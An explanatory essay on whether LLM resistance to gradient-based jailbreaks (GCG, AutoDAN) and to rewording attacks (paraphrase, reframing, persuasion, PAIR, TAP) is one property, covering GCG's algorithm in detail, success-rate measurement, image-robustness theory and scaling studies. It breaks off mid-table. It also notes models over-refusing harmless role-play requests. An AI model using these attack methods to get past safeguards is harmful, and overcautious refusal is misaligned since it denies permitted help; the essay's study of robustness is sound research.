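# Are resistance to gradient-based attacks and resistance to rephrasing the same property in large language models?

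## What the two kinds of attack are

Before releasing a large language model as a chatbot, developers usually train it to decline requests for harmful material, such as instructions for making weapons. Users can still obtain such material with specially written inputs, called jailbreaks or adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to these attacks is usually called robustness. Much of the research concerns two kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks use a computer search, guided by the model's own gradients, to find a string of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) to add to the request. Rephrasing attacks ask for the same thing in different words, using ordinary language. A robustness score covers only the attacks used to produce it, so it matters to readers whether a model that withstands one kind will also withstand the other.

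### One request, changed in two ways

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every question about folding paper, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A user types "Explain how to fold a paper crane" and the model refuses.

A gradient-based attack leaves that sentence unchanged and adds perhaps twenty tokens after it, mostly word fragments and stray punctuation in an order no person would write. A program searches for tokens that together make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If the search succeeds, the model answers the request about the crane.

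A rewording attack uses sentences that an ordinary person could type and needs no such string. The user might ask, "What are the steps for making an origami crane?", request a short story in which a teacher takes a pupil through every fold, or claim to run a craft class.

### Refusals, success rates and access

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still describes it as the most common approach to safety, though some developers have moved on. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give a safe answer whether or not that answer is a refusal. If a model of the newer kind doesn't refuse a harmful request, that is only weak evidence that an attack worked, because the model may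 have given a harmless reply.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts on which an attack obtains the harmful output. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of test inputs that a classifier marks as successful. Other papers count a request as a success if any of several attempts works, which can give a much higher ASR. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an ASR of 47.4% on GPT-3.5 with one added string, and 86.6% when a request counted as a success if any of four strings worked.

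Researchers also have to decide whether each attack succeeded. They may use a person, a search for refusal phrases, or another language model as the judge. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. Agreement ranged from 66% to 88%, and the weakest judge missed 74% of the jailbreaks. Searching for refusal phrases tends to count too many responses as jailbreaks. When Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked a small open model, they measured an ASR of 93.3% by that method and 62.6% when GPT-4o assessed the responses for harm. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the response could also change ASR by up to 30% under phrase matching.

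A judge whose errors depend on the attack can distort a comparison between two kinds of attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language-model judges can fall to near chance when the attack or the target model changes, partly because some attacks produce distorted text unlike anything in the judge's training. The judge's errors, rather than the model's behaviour, could therefore explain a gap in ASR between a gibberish string and a short story. The test requests can also mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation whose highest success rates, above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came from prompts about political activity that did not really ask for anything prohibited.

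A threat model defines which inputs an attacker may use, what they can see and how much effort they can put in. White-box access means access to the model's weights and gradients, as with a model that anyone can download. Black-box access means access to responses only. An attacker without white-box access can still optimise an attack on one model and use it on another, which is called transfer. Zou and colleagues optimised attack strings on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on commercial models. With several tries per request, the attacks succeeded on 46.9% of requests to GPT-4 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. They warn against simply ranking the models' robustness by these figures, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses and attacks often transfer well between models related in this way.

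### How GCG works

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced by Zou and colleagues, has been the standard gradient-based attack since 2023. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents devised new attack algorithms, still treats GCG as the main example and counts more than thirty methods derived from it.

A search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model opens its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it, as in "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane". They targeted the opening because many different complete answers would serve an attacker, and any one of them might be improbable. The attack relies on the model continuing as it began, which Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, had also observed with toxic text. The target repeats the request to favour strings that make the model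 answer it. If the target were "Sure" alone, a string telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would score just as well.

The quantity that GCG tries to make small, its loss, is

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | request, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the added string, t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the target opening, and p is the probability the model assigns to each target token given the request, the string and the earlier target tokens. The less probable a token is, the more it adds to the sum, and a token with probability 1 adds nothing. With ten target tokens and natural logarithms, L would be about 6.9 if each token had a probability of 0.5, and about 1.05 if each had a probability of 0.9.

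The difficulty is that tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000, twenty positions allow about 640,000 different single-token swaps, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. Gradients supply a shortlist. A token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary, and everything the model does after that is differentiable. One backward pass therefore yields an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how much L would change after a swap. The estimate is rough, since it treats a jump from one word to another as if it were a small nudge, and GCG uses it only to decide which swaps deserve a proper test. In the default settings of Zou and colleagues, each step runs as follows:

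1. At each of the 20 positions, list the 256 tokens whose gradients promise the largest fall in L.
2. Make 512 candidate strings, each differing from the current string by one token drawn at random from those lists.
3. Run the model on all 512 and compute L exactly.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest L and begin again.

After 500 steps, the attack has tested about 256,000 strings for one request. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients to shortlist swaps but fixed a single position before each step. GCG lets the position vary, which raised the success rate from 3% to 57% on the task of making the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful sentence. GCG can also minimise the sum of the losses for many requests. One string that Zou and colleagues optimised this way on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones.

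The result is usually gibberish because L contains no term for readability. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked at the tokens that rank highest when the search uses only the attack objective, and found almost none that a reader would accept as the next word. Grammar often allows few continuations. After "by inject", for example, the only natural one is usually "ing". Some GCG strings contain legible fragments, including instructions about how the answer should begin, but gibberish is common enough to allow a simple defence, the perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

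### Earlier attacks on images and text

GCG grew out of work on image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly visible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to find such changes, which is to compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image and move every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The paper argued that this works because the effects of these tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the output shifts by about εmn, which can be large when n is large even though no pixel changes noticeably.

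Text does not allow tiny changes of that kind. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead used gradients on one-hot vectors to choose which character to swap. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used a similar search to find short, often nonsensical strings that cause errors when added to any input. On examples where one sentence follows from another, one such string cut one model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The strings also transferred to other models, and they are clear forerunners of the strings GCG produces.

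These methods did poorly at first on chatbots with safety training. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried two of them on Vicuna, and the better one obtained toxic output in 8% of cases. They then tested the attacks on problems known to have a working input, and the attacks failed to find it. They concluded that a failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. GCG, published the following month, got a Vicuna model to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The tasks were not identical, but a low success rate for any gradient-based attack may mean either that the model is resistant or that the search is weak.

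### Paraphrase and reframing

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a network to reword sentences into a chosen grammatical form and used the results to fool text classifiers. Adding these paraphrases to the training data made the classifiers less sensitive to changes in syntax.

Researchers who study refusals use "rewording" to mean two different things. A paraphrase puts the same request in other words and adds no new context, purpose or task, as with "What are the steps for making an origami crane?" A reframing places the same underlying request in a new setting, such as a story, a history question or a claimed profession. A reframing can look like a paraphrase. Asking how people folded paper cranes in the past changes little except the tense of a verb, but it is a reframing because it turns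 a request for instructions into a question about history.

The kind of attack affects whether a changed response counts as a failure. Ebrahimi and colleagues had to restrict their word swaps because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer, so a classifier that changes its output has made no mistake. Added strings avoid this problem because, as Zou and colleagues point out, no extra text should make a harmful request acceptable. Paraphrases mostly avoid it too, since a model that refuses one version and answers the other is inconsistent. Reframing a request brings the problem back because it can change which answers are acceptable. For example, a model that must never teach anyone to fold paper may still properly answer a history question with a general account of paper folding in old Japan. The attack succeeds only if the reply contains the steps the model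 was supposed to withhold.

Small changes of wording can still have a large effect. Where GCG's strings had failed on GPT-3.5, one GCG author spent up to 30 seconds per request rewriting the readable part of the prompt by hand, and obtained nearly all of the remaining behaviours. Replacing the opening verb and its object was often enough. The author was revising prompts for the string attack, so the exercise does not measure the effect of paraphrase alone, but it does show that a string's failure on one wording does not reliably predict its failure on another.

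### Attacks that fall between

Persuasion falls between paraphrase and reframing. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew 40 techniques in 13 groups from social science, including logical appeals, expert endorsement and flattery, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using them. They call the results paraphrases, but that word is too narrow because the rewritten requests contain reasons that the originals lacked. In their harmless example, "Please quit smoking" becomes a short argument about disease and life expectancy. This is closer to reframing, although Zeng and colleagues rightly distinguish it from stories and role-play.

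Other attacks automate rewording with feedback. In PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, an attacker model writes a version of the request, the target model responds and a judge scores the response. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the version, response and score, then tries again. PAIR needs only black-box access and often succeeds within twenty queries. It instructs the attacker to use logical appeal, authority and role-playing, so most of what it produces is reframing. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP, which works much like PAIR but discards unpromising versions before they reach the target.

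Some attacks also search over tokens without using gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, randomly changed a string added to the prompt and kept the changes that raised the probability of an agreeable first word. This required the model's output probabilities, which is more than plain black-box access but less than white-box access. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) replaces gradients with beam search, which extends several promising strings in parallel.

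Gradient-based attacks can also produce fluent text. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, added penalties for clumsy language and for drifting from the original meaning. Their attack reduced one news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% with text that stayed close to the original in meaning. Zhu and colleagues developed AutoDAN, a similar attack on chatbots that generates a string from left to right and scores each new token both for the attack objective and for how naturally it follows. The strings pass perplexity filters and use strategies similar to those in handwritten jailbreaks, although the search had no examples to copy.

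"Gradient-based or not" and "gibberish or fluent" are thus separate distinctions, and the literature often runs them together. Chao and colleagues, for instance, divide attacks into token-level ones, which they describe as costly and often uninterpretable, and prompt-level ones, which carry meaning. All four combinations exist:

| | Mostly unreadable string | Fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| **Search uses gradients** | GCG (Zou and colleagues) | AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues); the classifier attack of Guo and colleagues |
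| **No gradients** | Random search for an added string (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | PAIR (Chao and colleagues); TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues); persuasion (Zeng and colleagues); rewording by hand |

The table helps interpret a result in which GCG fails and a story succeeds. The model's gradients may be a bad guide to the search, in which case random search might find a string that GCG missed. Or the model may have become good at disregarding odd text, in which case a fluent string from AutoDAN might succeed where gibberish does not. A test that compares GCG with rewording cannot distinguish these explanations, because it changes both the search method and the fluency of the text.

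### Three questions in one

To ask whether the two resistances are the same property is to ask at least three things, and the answers could differ.

Whether resistance to one kind of attack logically implies resistance to the other is a matter for definitions and proof. Even if someone guaranteed that no added string of up to twenty tokens would make a model comply with a given request, they would still have to show whether this implies anything about a reworded version of that request, with or without an added string.

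Only measurement can establish whether resistance to gradient-based attacks and resistance to rephrasing rise and fall together across models. Tan and colleagues found that GCG, a gradient-based attack, succeeded less often on the larger of the models they tried, and rephrasing may or may not follow the same pattern. The two kinds of resistance could also be correlated without any logical link, because developers who spend more on safety improve both.

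Both attacks might work by weakening a single internal signal that the model uses to recognise harmful requests. Or they might have different causes, with an added string suppressing that signal and a well-chosen story never triggering it. If the cause is shared, training against one attack ought to help against the other. If it is not, a developer could remove one weakness completely and leave the other unchanged.

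## What follows in theory from resisting one kind of attack

Robustness is defined only relative to a set of inputs. For a request r, let S(r) be the set of inputs an attacker may use to get r answered. A model is robust on S(r) if it refuses every input in S(r). Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a more careful definition requires the chance of a harmful answer to stay below a small threshold for every input in S(r).

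String attacks such as GCG and rewording attacks use different sets:

- Add(r) contains r followed by any string of up to 20 tokens.
- Reword(r) contains every text in ordinary language that makes the same underlying request as r, by paraphrase or by reframing.

Let r be "Explain how to fold a paper crane", which again stands in for a dangerous request. Reword(r) and Add(r) overlap, but neither contains the other. "What are the steps for making an origami crane?" is in Reword(r) but not in Add(r), because it does not begin with r. The original sentence followed by twenty punctuation marks is only in Add(r). "Explain how to fold a paper crane, as a teacher in a story would" is in both.

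Two imaginary programs show that robustness on one set does not imply robustness on the other. The first refuses any input containing the words "paper crane" and answers everything else. It is robust on Add(r) because no added string, however long, can remove those words. But it still answers the question about an origami crane, so it is not robust on Reword(r). The second refuses every readable request for folding instructions, however the user phrases it, but answers any input that ends with one particular run of twenty nonsense tokens. It is robust on Reword(r) but not on Add(r). No real chatbot works like either program. But since the definitions alone don't link the two kinds of resistance, any link in real models must come from how developers train the models or how the models process text.

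The length limit matters too. Twenty tokens are enough for a short reframing, and several hundred could hold a complete story and an instruction to disregard everything before it. A real guarantee for strings of that length would cover a great many reframings, but only those that follow the blunt original request, and that request may be what triggers the refusal.

### A failed search is not a guarantee

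Nobody has such a guarantee, because nobody can check the whole set. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² strings of exactly twenty tokens, and a standard GCG run tests about 256,000 of them. Gradients make those candidates far better than random picks, but almost all of the set remains unexamined. Reword(r) has no clear size, since deciding whether a text belongs to it takes a judgement about meaning.

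Claiming that no successful input exists is therefore much stronger than claiming that a particular search found none. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) defines robustness only by whether such an input exists, and notes that finding it may be computationally infeasible. A developer might be satisfied with infeasibility, but that claim depends on current search methods and the attacker's budget, so a better search can overturn it.

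Carlini and colleagues measured how much a search can miss by testing earlier attacks on problems with known solutions. They looked for text that GPT-2, a small early language model, almost always continues in the same way. After "Barack", for instance, the next token is nearly always "Obama". They then tried up to a million token sequences in front of such a text until one produced a rare continuation. If "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to produce a closing bracket. Each attack then had to find any sequence with the same effect. Brute force had already found one, so a perfect attack would have passed every test. An attack called ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests, and GBDA, which Guo and colleagues had used against text classifiers, passed 3.1%. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens, they still passed only 30.6% and 9.5%.

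These tests used only GPT-2 and came just before GCG, so they do not show how much GCG misses. The same researchers also attacked four chatbots that accept images. They could adjust pixels smoothly instead of swapping tokens, and they got toxic output every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed, and GCG soon did.

Weak searches are still a problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against most of them. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

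For attackers who can bypass text altogether, there is a proof that successful inputs exist. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied what happens when an attacker directly sets a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it converts tokens. Many layers in a modern transformer compute

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where LN is a normalisation step whose output stays within a fixed size, however large x becomes. The term f(LN(x)) is therefore bounded too. For any target output y, define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Because f(LN(x)) is bounded, F maps a sufficiently large ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a point x* in the ball with F(x*) = x*. Rearranging gives g(x*) = y, so some input produces the target. A stack of such layers has the same property.

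The result rules out complete robustness in embedding space, but not in text. Ordinary prompts can produce only the embeddings that correspond to tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not apply directly to prompt-based attacks. Proving that an input exists also doesn't make it easy to find. The proof starts from the target output y, so an attacker trying to obtain dangerous instructions this way might need to have them already.

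### Two results from image classifiers

Research on images offers one reason to expect different kinds of robustness to conflict and another to expect them to improve together.

The argument that resisting one kind of attack can conflict with resisting another comes from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They compared attacks that can change every feature of an input by a tiny amount with attacks that have a fixed limit on the total change but can apply it all to one feature. In their simplified task, a classifier predicts whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, each of which is very noisy and only slightly correlated with the label.

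Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and each leans toward the correct answer by 0.02. Their sum averages 200, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sum is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.04 moves the sum by 400 and reverses the typical answer, but a shift of 0.04 cannot reverse the strong feature. An attacker who can instead change the features by a total of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists only the first attack, and one that uses the sum resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier in this setting has an error rate of at least one half when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

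On real photographs the conflict was milder. A model trained against tiny changes to every pixel kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose between those changes and a small rotation or shift. Training on pixel changes alone had thus given almost no protection against the other attack. Training on both raised the 8.7% to 65.7%, about five points below the model's accuracy under the pixel attack alone. Resistance may also transfer mainly in one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, a 2025 paper, reports that training on small pixel changes improved resistance to most "semantic" attacks, such as natural-looking corruptions, whereas training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance to pixel changes.

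Combined attacks can be even more effective. On handwritten digits, a model trained on both pixel noise and rotations had 83.8% accuracy when the attacker chose one or the other, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine them. The equivalent in text is a reworded request followed by an added string, which is in neither Add(r) nor Reword(r).

The case for robustness improving together comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, who linked mistakes on randomly corrupted images to the existence of adversarial examples nearby. If a classifier is linear and makes errors at rate μ when each pixel receives random noise of standard deviation σ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

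d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An error rate of 1% with σ = 0.1 gives d ≈ 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, the noise typically moves the image a distance of 5.54. A mistake on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore implies a mistake more than twenty times closer, and an attacker can look for it deliberately. Neural networks are not linear, but most of those that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this prediction. Training on random noise also gave some protection against adversarial attacks, and adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images.

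That benefit did not extend to every kind of change. Adversarial training cut accuracy from about 85% to 55% on the most severe reductions in contrast, and it also hurt performance on severe fog. Ordinary mistakes don't fully explain adversarial examples, either. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses a result in which adversarial examples exist even for classifiers that make no errors on normal inputs.

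The two findings are compatible because Ford and colleagues connect random and deliberate changes of a similar kind, while Tramèr and Boneh compare changes that exploit different features. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem depends on an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating such distributions as evidence about real data, so it doesn't imply that resistance to added strings must conflict with resistance to rewording. Such a conflict is still possible in text. A model that relies on a few telltale words could resist added strings but miss a paraphrase, while one that weighs the overall meaning could recognize the paraphrase but be misled by twenty added tokens that each shift its output slightly.

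Diochnos and colleagues proved a version of the link between random and deliberate errors for discrete inputs. If a classifier errs on 1% of random 10,000-bit sequences, an attacker who may change about 117 bits in each can make it err on half of them. Prompts are not random bits, and language has no agreed measure of distance, so no such number applies to chatbots. Occasional failures on randomly paraphrased requests still matter, because a deliberate search would probably find more. The same reasoning may not apply to a story about a craft teacher, because changing the setting is more like adding fog to an image than adding random noise.

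Image research also shows that a gradient-based search can fail even when a model isn't robust. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, some digit classifiers learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. The gradient was zero below that threshold, so it could not guide the search towards the larger changes to a few pixels that would alter the answer. A model trained against three types of noise appeared to resist all of them, but its accuracy fell to about half under attacks that didn't rely on gradients. Ford and colleagues found that random noise could also expose false robustness, since several published defences that only hid useful gradients brought no improvement on noisy images. A language model that resists GCG but fails under rewording might have the same flaw, in which case it isn't robust on Add(r) either.

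### Two proposed causes of failure

None of this explains why safety training leaves gaps in the first place. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes.

The cause Wei and colleagues call competing objectives comes from training one model to do several things at once: continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that forces a choice between them. For example, if the user gets the model to open with an agreeable phrase, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. To check that the phrase itself mattered, Wei and colleagues also tried a neutral greeting in its place. GPT-4 produced the restricted material for 22% of 32 harmful prompts when asked to open with the agreeable phrase, and for 6% when asked to open with the greeting.

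The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Models learn language from a much wider range of text than safety training covers, so a model may understand a form of request that it never learned to refuse. For example, one attack that wrote requests in a standard computer encoding succeeded on 34% of prompts against GPT-4, which could read the encoding, but on only 3% against GPT-3.5, which mostly could not.

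Wei and colleagues did not test GCG, but both of their explanations imply that it should work. Competing objectives imply this because GCG is optimised to produce that kind of agreeable opening, and mismatched generalisation because strings of nonsense are rare in safety training. Whether rewording should work depends on its form. A plain paraphrase adds no rival objective, so it should fail unless safety training covered the subject very narrowly. A claimed profession or an educational purpose appeals to the model's training to be helpful, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes such contexts under competing objectives. A story or a history question may do the same, or may lie outside the examples on which the model learned to refuse.

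The theory predicts that training a model against one form of attack may leave other forms as effective as before. It does not predict that resistance to one of the two attacks will always come without resistance to the other, since both causes can explain both attacks. Claude v1.3 fits the prediction well. There is evidence that Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. Yet for each of the 32 prompts Wei and colleagues tested, at least one of 28 attacks worked.

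The two causes also imply different things about larger models. Wei and colleagues argue that size alone will not remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what developers train the model to do. Greater size could make mismatched generalisation worse, since a more capable model can interpret requests phrased in more ways. This argument applies most directly to unusual rewordings and encodings. It gives no clear prediction for meaningless strings, because a model that can interpret more forms of language need not be more responsive to nonsense.

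The account remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' inner workings or training data, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. The account's weakness is that it can usually explain a successful attack after the fact by saying that safety training did not reach far enough, so a useful test has to specify the gap in advance.

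### When a reframed request is a different request

So far we have assumed that a model should refuse every member of Reword(r). This assumption may not hold, because reframing a request can change which answers are acceptable.

Diochnos and colleagues supply a precise way to put this. They distinguish three definitions of a successful attack, which differ in what they compare with the model's response to the altered input. Applied to refusals, the definitions come out as follows:

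| Definition | The attack succeeds if the response to the altered request differs from | If policy allows the altered request and the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the model's response to the original request | Counts as a failure |
| Corrupted instance | the right response to the original request | Counts as a failure |
| Error region | the right response to the altered request | Not a failure |

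All three definitions agree on added strings and faithful paraphrases, which leave the right response unchanged, as long as the model correctly refused the original request. They can disagree on reframings, which may change the right response. Under the "prediction change" and "corrupted instance" definitions, even a model that followed its policy perfectly could then look fragile, so Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition. But that definition requires correct labels for altered inputs, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually don't have them. Someone has to decide the right response to each reframed request.

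The strength of the objection depends on the developer's policy. If the developer forbids the folding steps in every setting, the objection fails. If the developer allows craft teachers to have the steps, a user who claims to be one is a harder case, because the model cannot check the claim. If the developer has not specified whether the model should accept such claims, there is no settled right answer, so an attack success rate on those requests partly measures how the researchers read the policy.

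Scoring rules can hide this problem. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response to the original request as a successful attack, regardless of its accuracy or quality. This rule suits their aim of testing whether prompts get past refusals. It is less suitable for judging whether a model revealed something its policy required it to withhold, because a brief, harmless reply can be on topic.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes "invariance adversarial examples", in which a change to the input alters the correct answer but not the classifier's. A chatbot makes this error when it refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refused everything would be robust on every set but useless. Claude v1.3's perfect record against role-play looks less impressive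 because the model also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play settings.

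## Model size and resistance to gradient-based attacks

Several studies have found that gradient-based attacks succeed less often on larger language models. The theory of Wei and colleagues gives no particular reason to expect this. Size itself may be responsible, but larger models also often have different safety training from smaller ones. Each step of a search also takes more compute on a larger model, so a researcher with a fixed amount of compute may stop too early.

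### Three models from three developers

Tan and colleagues found the steepest decline when they ran GCG against three open models on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They ran each attack ten times and used GPT-4o as the judge. The average ASR was 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more irregular loss landscape. On this account, L rises and falls more erratically as tokens change, so a search that always takes the best available swap gets stuck sooner.

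The comparison can't show that size caused the decline, because the three models come from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, which used different training data and safety training. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Tan and colleagues observe that these steps often include an assessment of whether the answer would be harmful, which may give the model a chance to refuse that the other two lack.

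Their second set of requests also suggests that resistance depends on more than size. These requests, written by GPT-4o, ask for harmful computer scripts. The three success rates were 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3%. The gap between the two smaller models shrank to 2.7 percentage points, less than the typical variation between runs, while ASR on the largest model tripled from the first set. Tan and colleagues suspect that the largest model's reasoning is worse at recognising harmful intent in code. If they are right, some of its resistance on ordinary requests comes from assessing the request, and an irregular landscape explains only part of the decline in ASR.

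The search was also short, with 200 steps per run and 100 candidates per step. Each run therefore tested about 20,000 strings, less than a tenth of the number in GCG's default settings. Tan and colleagues chose this budget to keep the experiments manageable. A search long enough for a model with half a billion parameters may be much too short for one forty times larger.

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found that the attack success rate (ASR) on Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. However, they had limited computing power and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found little connection between size and ASR within model families.

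### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested many more models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used ten from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models come close to a controlled experiment because they share a design and were trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens.

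Most of the tests involved classification. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned the models to do six tasks:

- recognise spam
- tell positive film reviews from negative ones
- pick the more helpful of two conversations
- pick the more harmless of two conversations
- check whether two passwords match
- decide which of two words is longer

An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This criterion avoids relying on unreliable judges, but a spam filter making a mistake differs from a chatbot giving dangerous instructions. Howe and colleagues therefore added a seventh task, in which they sent harmful requests to the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and had GPT-4o decide whether the model had answered. They counted only requests that the model had refused before the attack.

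All three attacks add a string to the end of the prompt. The first tries random ten-token strings until one works or the budget runs out. The second, GCG, also adds ten tokens. The third, BEAST, uses beam search and adds 25 tokens.

Larger models were more resistant on some classification tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more resistant on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. Results were similarly mixed for BEAST and the random attack.

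The refusal task was the exception, because ASR fell steadily as the models got larger. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received but the classifiers had not. This is reasonable, but the refusal task also differed in other ways, including its output type and its use of a judge, and it covered only one model family. The smallest model refused only about 56% of harmful requests before any attack, and only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90%. The success rates for different sizes therefore come from different sets of requests.

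Howe and colleagues ran GCG against the classifiers for only ten steps on three of the tasks and two steps on the others, so that success rates would not all reach 0% or 100%. With 128 candidates per step, the search tested at most 1,280 strings. The results show how easily a quick search finds a working string, but they provide little evidence about whether one exists.

When Howe and colleagues gave the attacks more computing power, success rose smoothly at every size. They describe the trend with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

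log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computing power used for the attack as a share of that used to pretrain the model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, using a hundred times as much computing power would multiply the odds by ten, which would raise a success rate of 10% to about 53%. Larger models usually had a lower value of a, so extra computing power helped the attacker less, but this was not true for every task and attack. As long as a is positive, the formula implies that a persistent attacker will eventually succeed against a model of any size, although nobody has tested it that far.

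Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more steps to reach a given success rate. Attacks on Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number of steps at every size, but each step required more compute on a larger model. An attacker with limited compute would therefore find larger models harder to break in both families.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

Developers can also use adversarial training to make a model more resistant to the attack. Howe and colleagues did this in rounds. In each round, they ran GCG on the current version of the model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They gradually lengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 because the short version soon stopped working.

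On several tasks, five rounds of training reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but they needed more computing power overall because each example required more computation.

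Howe and colleagues explain the refusal result this way: if larger models also learn more from each example of safety training, the same training would leave them more resistant. One weakness of this explanation is that refusal training mostly consists of readable requests, so it may not build resistance to attack strings as adversarial training does. Another is that the larger models in these experiments kept any initial advantage but did not increase it, which suggests that part of their apparent efficiency came from that advantage.

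How far the protection extended to other attacks depended on how much the attack changed:

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
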